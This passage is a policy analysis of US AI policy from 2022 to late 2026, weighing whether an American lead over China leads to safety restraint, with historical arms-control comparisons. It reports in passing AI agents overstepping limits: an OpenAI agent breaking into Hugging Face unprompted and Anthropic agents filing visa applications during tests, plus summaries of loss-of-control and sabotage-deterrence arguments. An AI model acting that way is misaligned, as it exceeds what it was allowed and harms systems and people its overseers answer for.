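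Public pressure helped stop nuclear tests in the atmosphere and may have hastened the end of the biological weapons programme. It failed to stop MIRVs, even with a large majority of the Senate behind it. The difference may be that fallout was already reaching people's homes, while MIRVs only made a future war more likely. Most of the risks that worry AI researchers also concern future harm, although the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 did some visible damage.

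Cost also played a part. The United States went ahead with MIRVs, which were cheap for what they did. In the same years it accepted strict limits on missile defence, a much more expensive system that had survived a Senate vote in 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. The briefing note on SALT says that Congress would not have paid for the full system under any circumstances. But cost doesn't explain the decision on the hydrogen bomb, which Truman approved although the advisory committee said that nobody could estimate its price.

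Verification had less effect on American decisions than officials often claimed. The United States gave up biological weapons without a way to check on the Soviets, and it stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 before the two sides had agreed on inspections. Krepon thinks the government could have monitored a ban on MIRV tests without inspectors, and that its real aim was to keep its freedom of action. Verification matters more after the decision is made, because without inspections the Soviets could run a huge biological weapons programme and prepare a series of nuclear tests in secret.

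The best single explanation for this restraint is that what was given up had little value. The military could manage without biological weapons or tests that destroyed satellites, and biologists could do other experiments. Nuclear tests were valuable, but Eisenhower and Kennedy expected limits on them to preserve the American advantage. In all five cases, the country expected to be about as strong after the decision as before it. Each time, the government or the scientists stopped only one type of weapon or test, or one set of experiments, and carried on with related work.

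The hydrogen bomb complicates this account. The advisory committee thought the country would be just as safe without it, but Truman and the Joint Chiefs disagreed. The outcome depended on how much the decision-makers valued the technology, as it does in the modified version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model.

### How similar these cases are to AI

In most of these cases the government owned the technology or paid for it. Nixon could end the biological weapons programme with an order, and the White House could stop virus experiments by withholding grants. But private companies develop frontier AI with their own money and earn tens of billions of dollars a year from it. Zaidi and Dafoe list private development as one of the main differences between AI and early nuclear technology, along with AI's much greater economic value and the difficulty of foreseeing its dangers.

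They also point out that adding nuclear weapons becomes less useful once a country can survive an attack and strike back. This is why the advisory committee could argue in 1949 that the existing stockpile was enough. AI has no obvious equivalent. A better model is useful to a company or an army however good the last one was, so it is harder to argue that existing models are enough.

MIRVs are probably the closest military parallel to AI. They improved an existing system, cost little for what they did, and were most useful to the country that had them first. Officials correctly predicted that the Soviet Union would copy them within a decade. Stopping was also easier before testing finished than after deployment. An AI company that has trained a dangerous model has a similar problem, because it has already paid for the model and thieves can copy it.

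Recombinant DNA is the closest civilian case, because it later became the basis of a large industry. Its history after companies entered the field is not encouraging. Genentech, the first major biotechnology company, began in 1976, and several groups were soon racing to make human insulin in bacteria. Scientists at the University of California in San Francisco used genetic material that the NIH had not yet approved. A Harvard team took its experiments to a military laboratory in England to meet the American safety rules. Genentech succeeded first, in 1978, using artificial genes, which the rules treated more leniently. Most researchers followed the rules, but the rules did not stop the race. The seven-month pause had come before anyone had a product to lose, whereas AI companies already have products and investors.

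A handful of firms control most frontier AI development. A slowdown would therefore need the agreement of far fewer people than scientists needed in 1974, but those firms might not agree to it.

### The choice of cases

Five out of eight is not a meaningful rate of restraint, because people study cases in which someone argued about stopping and tend to forget technologies that a country developed without such a debate. American leaders never seriously considered giving up jet fighters, stealth aircraft or precision-guided bombs while they were ahead. Counting all such technologies would make restraint look rare.

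There is also a bias in the other direction, toward cases where restraint failed, because a weapon that a government drops early may never become famous. The United States could have put nuclear weapons in orbit, but in 1966 President Johnson pushed through a treaty against it, over the military's objections. MIRVs, by contrast, are well known partly because people came to regret them.

The nuclear cases are not independent, either, because they involve one rival and many of the same officials, and each decision affected the next. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the whole period of atomic diplomacy they study as a single observation, since one large shock could have changed how it ended. They recommend looking at how people reasoned at each step instead of relying on the outcome, so Killian's 1958 advice and Tolman's 1946 memo are more informative than the totals.

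The list's most serious gap is that it has few cases that, like AI, involve private developers, large profits and a foreign rival close behind. It also has no cases in which the United States was clearly behind, so we can't tell from it whether a country with no lead would have been even less cautious. The table gives the answers for the eight cases.

| Case | Was the US ahead? | What did it give up? | Main reason | Did the rival follow? | How did it end? |
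|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Yes, no one else had the bomb | Nothing; it offered to give up its bombs in stages | Distrust of the Soviets and confidence in the lead | No | Soviet test in 1949, then an arms race |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–50 | Yes in atomic bombs, by a shrinking margin | Nothing, against its advisers' recommendation | Fear that the Soviets would build one first | No restraint to follow | Both countries had the weapon by 1955 |
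| Nuclear tests, 1958–63 | Yes in most warhead design | All tests for almost three years; later, all but underground tests | Fallout, and hope of preserving the lead | Yes, until it broke the moratorium in 1961; then it joined the treaty | Testing moved underground |
| Multiple warheads, 1968–74 | Yes in technology and warheads, but not in missile numbers | Nothing | Cheap firepower | No restraint to follow | Soviet deployment from 1974; regret among some US officials |
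| Biological weapons, 1969 | Probably | Its whole offensive programme | Low military value | It signed a treaty and cheated | The US kept to its decision |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Yes | Some experiments for about seven months | Scientists' fear of accidents | Western scientists did; the Soviets secretly pursued weapons | Safety rules, later relaxed |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–17 | Yes, as the largest funder | New federal funding for some experiments | Laboratory accidents | No clear rival | Funding resumed with extra review |
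| Anti-satellite missile tests, 2022 | Yes in satellites; it had already shown it could destroy one | Tests that destroy satellites | Debris, and little need for more tests | Russia and China refused; dozens of other countries joined | A UN resolution, but no binding treaty |

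## What Washington has said and done about winning the AI race

In the older cases, American leaders held back when they expected to lose little by doing so. Two administrations have now had four years to decide how to use the country's lead in AI. President Biden's officials did more about safety than President Trump's have, and they also thought the lead was longer. At first sight, this fits the idea that a lead makes a government more cautious.

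### The lead under Biden

US export controls had aimed to keep the country a couple of generations ahead in technology. On 16 September 2022 Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said this was no longer enough, and that in technologies such as advanced chips the country had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Unlike the old goal, the new one has no point at which the country would be far enough ahead to ease off.

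Three weeks later, and nearly two months before ChatGPT was released, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips and the equipment needed to make them. Officials justified the rules by saying that the Chinese state could use such chips to design weapons, speed up military planning and monitor its citizens. They did not present the rules as a way to give American companies time for safety work.

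On 30 October 2023 Biden signed an executive order on AI safety. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, which was more than any publicly known model had used. A company training one had to notify the government, describe how it protected the model from theft and hand over the results of its safety tests. The order gave officials no power to delay training or block release, so a company could have complied with little or no slowdown.

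About a month later Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told a defence forum that the United States was a couple of years ahead of China in AI and couldn't let it catch up. A lead that long would cover the whole delay Amodei now wants, but Raimondo concluded that America should deny China its best chips. In November 2024 she also told a meeting of government AI safety institutes that it wasn't smart to advance as quickly as possible without thinking about the consequences. The Biden administration, which had two months left, never turned this concern into a limit on anyone's training.

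It would be unfair to make too much of this. If Amodei is right that a slowdown in 2023 would have taught researchers little, Biden's officials had a long lead but not much reason to use it.

In its last weeks, the administration tried to speed up AI development at home by offering federal land for data centres, and it proposed limits on chip exports to most of the world. Officials explaining those limits to reporters estimated the US lead over China at six to 18 months.

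### Trump's first year

Trump revoked Biden's safety order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier on the grounds that the order held back innovation, so it can't have been a reaction to DeepSeek's R1 model, which was released the same day. On 23 January Trump signed an order that made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan. The following week, R1 caused a crash in Nvidia's share price and gave Trump a better argument for the policy he had already chosen. He called it a wake-up call for American industry.

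Vice President JD Vance presented the policy at an international AI summit in Paris in February. He told the other governments that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety, and that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", though he said some safety concerns were still valid. He also said the United States was the leader in AI and intended to remain so.

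Vance sounded less certain in May, when the columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it became dangerous. He said he didn't know, because China might not pause, and Americans could then end up under the power of Chinese AI. Unlike his objection in Paris, this one leaves open that a pause might be a good idea, and a long enough lead would partly answer it. This is the closest any senior administration official came in 2025 to the reasoning that supporters of a lead attribute to Washington.

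The promised plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out in July 2025. To speed up American AI, the administration undertook to:

- find and remove federal rules that hold back AI, and review the Federal Trade Commission's past investigations for the same reason
- take a state's AI laws into account when giving out federal money for AI
- shorten environmental reviews for data centres, chip factories and power supplies, and open federal land to them
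- encourage companies to publish open-weight models
- get government agencies, the armed forces and private industry to adopt AI faster
- help companies sell complete packages of American chips, models and software to friendly countries.

On safety and security, it undertook to:

- fund research into how AI models work, how to control them and how to make them reliable
- have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons
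- create a centre where companies and agencies could share warnings about AI threats to infrastructure
- prepare the government to respond when AI systems fail
- make federally funded laboratories buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders and customers.

The second list has a serious purpose. Officials acknowledged in the plan that even developers often can't explain why a frontier model behaves as it does, which makes such models hard to trust in defence. But no company has to wait for any of this work to succeed. If the Center's tests found that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, nothing in the plan would stop its developer from releasing it or training the next one.

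In the plan, officials also proposed turning America's lead in models, chips and data centres into "an enduring global alliance" of countries that use American technology. This depends on selling a lot of it before China can offer something as good, so a slowdown would make the alliance harder to build.

### The fight over state laws

Without a federal law, most of the legal pressure on American companies to be careful comes from the states. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law in December.

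Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to override such laws. In May the House voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Late in the year Republican leaders tried and failed to put a ban into the annual defence bill. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that set up a team of government lawyers to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from them. He had warned in November that China would easily catch up if American companies had to follow 50 sets of rules.

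Trump's order called for a single national standard that would be "minimally burdensome", which suggests he objected to strict rules as well as to rules that differ between states. The state laws he objected to require companies to write and publish safety plans, which takes a small fraction of the months they spend training a model. If the administration considers even this a threat to the lead, it would presumably object much more to a 90-day wait before training.

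### Selling the H200

The administration was less protective of the lead in its policy on chip sales. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the export rules. It reversed the block in July, and in August it agreed to let the sales go ahead in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is roughly six times as powerful.

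Trump said the sales would support American jobs, strengthen manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, and would not harm national security because the deal excluded Nvidia's newer chips, Blackwell and Rubin. Other officials argued that if Chinese developers could buy from Nvidia, they would stay dependent on its software, and Huawei would earn less money to improve its own chips. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had said of the H20 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology.

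Under the rough rule for converting compute into months, chip sales that added a quarter to the compute of Chinese AI companies would shorten the American lead by about a month, as would a one-month training delay that did not slow China. The delay would give the United States a month for safety work. The chip sales would instead give it tariff revenue, which at the 25 per cent rate would come to $12.5 billion a year if Nvidia sold the full $50 billion a year that its chief executive thinks the Chinese market is worth.

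Beijing is discouraging purchases, so the actual loss is probably much smaller. The strategic argument might also be right that the sales would protect the lead in the long run by holding back Huawei. But even then, the chips would be used to train Chinese models in the meantime, so the administration would be accepting a shorter lead now for something it wants later, which is also what people who want a safety slowdown propose.

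The H200 decision therefore fits neither side's argument well. It contradicts the claim that Washington refuses to slow down because it can't risk losing a single month. Trump justified the sales partly by pointing out that American customers already had better chips, so he was willing to give up part of an advantage because he thought it was secure. Supporters of a lead also expect the government to give up part of a secure advantage, but for the sake of safety.

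Congress may limit such sales. Democrats have opened an investigation into the Commerce Department's approvals, according to *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a client briefing by the law firm WilmerHale.

### Trump's answer to the calls for a slowdown

When Amodei called for pacing on 12 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported him, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated agreement. Trump rejected the idea the next day at his golf resort in Ireland, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*. He said the US was ahead and should stay there, called the warnings exaggerated, and blamed "negative forces" for them, according to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

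On 14 September Trump telephoned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the whole thing was a hoax. "The robots are not going to be taking over the world," he said (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a strong and smart president. This was the third time in three days that he had pushed back against calls for AI safety rules (Scribner, 2026, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*).

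Trump was making two separate objections. The first, that slowing down would endanger the lead, would be weaker if the lead were longer. The second, that there is no serious danger, doesn't depend on the lead's length. A president who considers the danger a hoax will race however far ahead the US is, like the leader in the modified race model who thinks the risk is smaller than the harm from delay. Trump could be exaggerating, and presidents do change their minds about risks, but extending the lead with more chip controls wouldn't change his.

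David Sacks differed slightly, telling the companies that if their unreleased models frightened them, he supported their decision to be responsible, but that they should "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He was much more hostile to compulsory measures, and in August had called a proposed body for testing models before release a "DMV for AI", after the American offices where drivers queue for their licences. He predicted that it would slow companies down horribly and that China would win, as quoted in *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) on Freedom Bunker, a partisan blog that admires him.

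These statements mean Washington would let a company slow down but would not make its competitors do the same. Congress was no more willing to require a slowdown. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings had met "political intransigence" both there and in the White House.

### The midterm elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 256 of the 435 House seats and 55 of the 100 Senate seats by WilmerHale's count. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, doubts that AI decided many people's votes but thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely.

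The National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* describes the Democrats' proposals. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the committee responsible for technology, wants enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reporting. Others want to make developers liable for harm their systems cause. A few would go much further, including Representative Greg Casar, who answered Amodei's second essay by calling for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports. Congress is also now much less likely to override state AI laws.

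Audits could delay a model's release. To delay training, Congress would have to adopt something like Amodei's proposals of 30 November, which include a power to halt the development of dangerous models and a requirement that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build its successor. A bill would normally need 60 votes in the Senate, five more than the Democrats have. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house, which would require at least 34 votes in the House and 12 in the Senate beyond the Democrats' own.

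Much therefore depends on Trump. He has reminded people of his veto since the elections, but on 4 December he told reporters that he didn't want to be "vetoing everything for two years", according to WSOC-TV's *The Latest*. The commentator Bill O'Reilly would be surprised if Trump vetoed a bill regulating AI, though IBTimes UK's *Bill O'Reilly Says Trump Is 'Not Scared' of AI* (2026) points out that this is only O'Reilly's expectation. The same article cites a September poll in which 64 per cent of American adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 67 per cent disapproved of how Trump was handling it. He therefore has a political reason to make some concession.

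The White House does not appear to have replied to Amodei's essay in the days after he published it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that on 3 December officials met the companies that had signed the White House's voluntary safety accord and agreed on dates for audits and internal controls. None of the announced commitments limits how fast anyone develops AI. The next day Trump travelled to a chip factory in Arizona to promote AI as a source of jobs.

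Voters may slow AI more than Congress does, though not for safety reasons. More than 30 local and state measures to restrict data centres passed in November, and many supporters of such limits worry about electricity bills. According to Hashim, Goldman Sachs warned investors that temporary bans could affect about 45 per cent of the planned growth in American data-centre capacity. If American compute would otherwise double in a year and the bans prevented 45 per cent of the increase, the country would have about 22 per cent less compute than planned. By the rule used above, that would shorten the lead by a little over a month. Companies would probably build some of the lost capacity elsewhere, but any they couldn't replace would shorten the lead without necessarily prompting more safety work.

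### Words and conduct in 2026

What Trump says about AI does not always match what his government does. In June 2026, three months before he called the warnings a hoax, his government forced Anthropic to withdraw a new model, Claude Fable 5. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that two days after the model's release, Amazon's chief executive told the White House that people could get around its safeguards. Senior officials spent about a day trying to persuade Anthropic to take the model down. When that failed, they imposed export controls that left the company no choice. Garekar writes that the government had to use export law because the United States has no safety law for AI. The ban, which also covered the more powerful Mythos 5, lasted a couple of weeks.

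By the end of that month the White House was also seeking limits on new OpenAI models. *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) calls this an abrupt change of policy. Trump also signed the safety accord barely two weeks after saying that a smart president was a sufficient safeguard. Predictions of the government's behaviour in June based on Vance's speech in Paris would have been wrong.

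Still, officials intervened only over who could use a finished model and how well its safeguards worked. They did not stop Anthropic from training the next one, and another order Trump signed in June left companies to decide whether the government would review their new models. The task force he created in October has told companies to report incidents, and its head has warned them that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). But Trump defined its purpose as ensuring that America continues to lead the world in superintelligence, according to *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (iDNES.cz, 2026). So far, his government's actions on the speed of development have matched his words.

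The lead also seems to have played little part in the June decision. Officials were worried that criminals or foreign agents would misuse Fable, and they would have worried about that even if China's models had been as good. They may have felt freer to withdraw an American model because no Chinese company had an equal, but none of them has said so publicly. Treasury Secretary Bessent came closest in May, but he said the lead had brought China to talks on guardrails, not that it let America slow down.

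### Caution and the size of the lead

The next table compares what officials said about the lead with what the government was doing about safety at the time.

| Date | Estimated American lead | Federal policy on AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | A couple of years (Raimondo) | Companies had to report on their largest models |
| January 2025 | Six to 18 months (Biden's officials) | The same reporting rules |
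| Early to mid 2025 | Three to six months (Sacks) | No reporting rules; voluntary testing and research |
| June 2026 | Six to nine months (Sacks, after leaving office) | Voluntary review, and a brief ban on two models |

The table supports the argument for a lead less than it first appears to. The government did most about safety when the lead looked longest, least when it looked shortest, and a little more when it had grown again. But the biggest change in policy came with a change of president, and Trump's party had promised that policy change half a year before DeepSeek made the lead look short.

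Comparing the same administration at different times removes that problem. Biden's officials lowered their estimate of the US lead from a couple of years to as little as six months without relaxing their safety rules. Under Trump, the estimate rose by about three months and the government became somewhat more willing to intervene, which fits the argument. But the models of June 2026 were also far more capable of cyberattacks than those of early 2025, and officials gave that as their reason for acting.

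## Security arguments for caution that Washington has accepted

The officials who forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable in June took seriously the chance that the model would help hackers, though they had no interest in slowing AI down. Washington also listens to warnings that a model might help someone attack a power grid or make a virus, that a spy might steal it, that it might escape its developer's control or fail a soldier who relied on it, and that an accident might turn the public against the whole industry. An official can accept all of these arguments and still want America to win the race, because most of the remedies don't reduce America's lead over China and some protect it.

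### Testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons

The Biden administration set up the AI Safety Institute in the Commerce Department in 2023 to test advanced models. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Since Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", it has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the first renaming as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security". But the work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, and the staff still test whether models can help with cyberattacks and with biological and chemical weapons.

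In May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. OpenAI and Anthropic already had such agreements and renegotiated them. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often hand over versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

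The centre depends on the companies' goodwill because it can't demand a model or block a release, and as of May no law made it permanent. It is also exposed to politics. A new director lost the job after four days, reportedly because he had worked for Anthropic. In October the White House planned to move three of the centre's senior officials into its own offices because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move would bring them closer to the people who make decisions but wouldn't give them new powers.

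In May 2026 the White House considered a draft order that proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The order Trump signed on 2 June made the review voluntary and cut it to 30 days. Your AI Reference (2026), citing the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the change to fears that a longer review would make the United States less competitive with China.

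That account of the motive is second-hand, but if it is right, it is some of the most direct evidence of how officials treat the lead. A 90-day wait that applied only to releases would not necessarily have shortened the American lead in capability, but officials apparently still thought it was too much.

The text of the order, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up this process:

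1. Officials develop a classified test of how good models are at cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer may ask whether a model it is working on counts.
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", outside organisations that get a model early so that they can strengthen their defences.
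4. The government helps to choose the partners.

If a developer ran its own final tests during the same 30 days, the review would cause no delay. The order also states that the process does not authorise compulsory licensing for developing or releasing a model. The classified test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology wouldn't qualify.

Officials had until the start of August to work out the details with the companies. On 3 August the White House said it had met the deadline, but it wouldn't say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)). Forlini (2026) reported in Fortune the next day that only the companies that might take part would learn the details. The framework was still secret on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House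 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). This secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the review has delayed any models.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard for tests of hacking ability and decides which models meet it, so nobody independent can catch its mistakes. There may be good reasons to keep such tests secret, but the paper proposes that federally funded research centres check them, since the centres' contracts limit outside work and they don't depend on money from AI developers.

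### Protection from theft and reliability in war

Of these dangers, theft is the easiest to reconcile with racing China. In October 2026, prosecutors accused an OpenAI engineer of hiding a recording device in an office where the company held confidential meetings. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said the case showed why winning the race was a matter of national security (Frudd, 2026, *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage*).

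So far the federal government has responded mainly by helping the companies. A presidential memorandum of 5 June, NSPM-11, directs defence and intelligence officials to work with industry on securing data centres and advanced AI. This could include sharing information, joint testing and technical support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 November the Justice Department announced an AI task force to coordinate prosecutions and protect American leadership from foreign agents and criminals. Its instructions, quoted in Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), include advising on laws that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation".

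Better security would make a slowdown less risky, because China would find it harder to steal what American companies had already built. It would also slow research a little if staff had to work under tighter restrictions. But the companies could use the extra lead for anything, and nobody in government has suggested that they use it to slow down.

NSPM-11 also requires that any AI system the armed forces and intelligence agencies adopt be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", even though its purpose is to get them the best models faster. Requirements like this can slow the government's use of AI, but they don't affect when a developer can train a model. In November Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and buys the service's equipment, published a four-phase plan for adopting AI, described in ExecutiveGov's *AFMC Issues Data Strategy & Implementation Plan*. The command has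 to meet the conditions of each phase before it starts the next, and the first phase alone takes about six months.

The military also has a different idea of a controllable model from most safety researchers. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. Anthropic believed that removing the limits would make its model less safe, whereas a commander considers a model unreliable if it declines an order.

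### Loss of control as a problem of hacking

The possibility that people will lose control of AI is the main reason anyone wants a long slowdown, and Washington's response to it has been mixed. In his first days back in office in January 2025, Trump said AI could become "the rabbit that gets away". Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, took this as a sign that he understood the danger. Twenty months after that remark, Trump called the industry's warnings a hoax.

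His officials worry about a narrower version of the problem, in which AI agents break into computer systems without anyone telling them to, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face in July. The Congressional Research Service sees a broader shift in federal policy, from making AI systems share human values to protecting those systems and the country from attack. An agent that hacks a company on its own raises both concerns, which is probably why it got officials' attention when more abstract warnings hadn't.

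On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leading AI companies signed the White House Accord. The companies promised internal checks on their models, external audits and board oversight, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. The Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

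The companies set themselves deadlines when they met officials on 3 December. CNA reports that by 31 December they are to have an internal team and an external auditor monitoring the safety of their models, and to announce how they will check that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". By 31 January 2027, minimum standards for these controls are due, and a committee of each company's board is supposed to have met to review compliance.

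These commitments come closer to covering training than anything else the administration has obtained. An agent still in training can break into a computer, so serious controls would have to cover unreleased models too. An auditor who found such a break-in might persuade a company's board to stop the training run. But the published commitments don't require the board to stop it, and the companies choose and pay the auditors.

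### Accidents and the "Super Intelligence Force"

Some supporters of safety rules argue that carelessness would make America lose its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* predicts that governments would overreact to a catastrophe. Even a small disaster, such as a terrorist group making a handful of people ill with an AI-assisted weapon, could affect the AI industry the way the attacks of 11 September 2001 affected aviation. If so, mild rules now would place little burden on the industry and help it avoid harsh ones later.

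The government has drawn a more limited conclusion, that it should hear about accidents quickly. This is a priority of the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created on 4 October with Clayton in charge. Its charter raises the question of whether companies should be legally required to report security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get around their safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Clayton gave the example of Anthropic's agents, which had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests. Officials told Anthropic to help the victims of such incidents repair their systems and to prevent more of them. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said in an interview covered by MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026).

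The task force adopted its charter in mid-October (Gold (2026), *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). At its first meeting, it asked the president's science advisers to study three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026)). It has 120 days to report to Trump, so its recommendations are due in February 2027. The report must also cover the possible consequences of too much regulation.

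Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the White House AI task force, wants companies to test models before release and the government to verify the results itself. But he told CNBC that there was "no magical kill switch" and that America's adversaries would carry on if the US slowed down, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Clayton, another of the task force's leaders, wants the government to stay informed without "holding people back". Both men hold companies responsible for accidents, which leaves each company to decide whether to slow down to avoid one.

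### Sabotage and talks with China

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) makes another security argument, which gives the leader a reason for restraint that doesn't depend on having time to spare. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

1. A country that alone controlled superintelligence might be able to dominate every other country. If it lost control of its AI, other countries would suffer too.
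2. Its rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop it, whether or not they expect it to succeed.
3. They also have the means. They can spy on the project, use cyberattacks to spoil its training runs and, in the last resort, bomb its data centres.
4. A country that understands this won't make an all-out attempt at superintelligence, because it expects its rivals to wreck the attempt.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. In their account, a longer American lead has the opposite effect from the one Amodei hopes for. It gives China more reason to attack before the gap becomes permanent, so the United States has to be careful because it is ahead.

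The main objection is that nobody would know when to attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI companies improve their models a little every few months, and no single training run is obviously the one that leads to dominance. A rival could start a war over an ordinary product if it acts early, or be too late if it waits for proof, especially if AI is speeding up research inside the company. One reply is that uncertainty can also deter, since a leader who doesn't know what would provoke an attack will stay well short of it. This might work against one huge national project, but it is less convincing for several competing companies, none of which may think it is seeking world power.

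Washington's policy towards China on AI safety is to hold talks. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue* (2026). The channel could keep an accident from becoming a military crisis, but it doesn't commit either country to slow AI development.

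In April 2025, Brundage and Werner had argued for going further. They think export controls can only delay China from getting very powerful AI, so America should use the time to negotiate. Chinese leaders would have more room to take precautions of their own if they believed American AI didn't threaten the Communist Party's rule. Each country could check that the other was keeping its promises by tracking its use of computing power. In the race models, reassuring the follower would lower its enmity. An agreement would also answer Kupor's objection that adversaries would carry on, but only if the checks worked.

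### Bills in Congress

Some members of Congress want to replace these voluntary arrangements with law. In September 2025, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for the most advanced models. A developer that refused to take part couldn't deploy its model and would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill would let the government keep a model off the market, but it wouldn't make developers wait before training one.

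The Congressional Research Service cites two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require developers to evaluate certain systems before deployment, but it mainly addresses discrimination in decisions in areas such as jobs and housing. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would provide for security testing of frontier models, was still a discussion draft in July 2026. Several members of Congress have also drafted bills to give the federal testing centre a permanent legal basis.

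By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills. Any that haven't become law when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### Cheap measures and their limits

These measures barely slow AI development. Astral Codex Ten estimates that testing for dangerous capabilities costs a large company about $25 million, or roughly a thousandth of the cost of training a model like GPT-6. People at AI companies told Astral Codex Ten that delays and extra staff might raise this to one per cent. Independent audits and devices that track chips' locations might add another one per cent. An American advantage in computing power of 10 to 1 would then fall to about 9.8 to 1, which would shorten the lead by about three days under the rough rule for converting compute into months.

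The estimate of one or two per cent is a good answer to people who say that safety testing would let China win the race. It is low because such testing is far from a slowdown and leaves almost all of a company's time and chips for building the next model. The estimate does not cover a compulsory 90-day wait before training, which would be a different kind of measure.

None of the federal measures is known to have delayed a model's training. The clearest delay officials have caused is the brief ban on Fable and Mythos, which were already finished. OpenAI interrupted its training in 2026, but that was the company's own decision.

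Some critics think the measures are too weak to do much even about releases. The Congressional Research Service warns that the voluntary review will miss dangers if big developers stay out, if the NSA defines covered models narrowly or if 30 days is too short. Among House Democrats, Lori Trahan says the task force lacks a lasting strategy with authority from Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asks whether it will produce real protections or only publicity.

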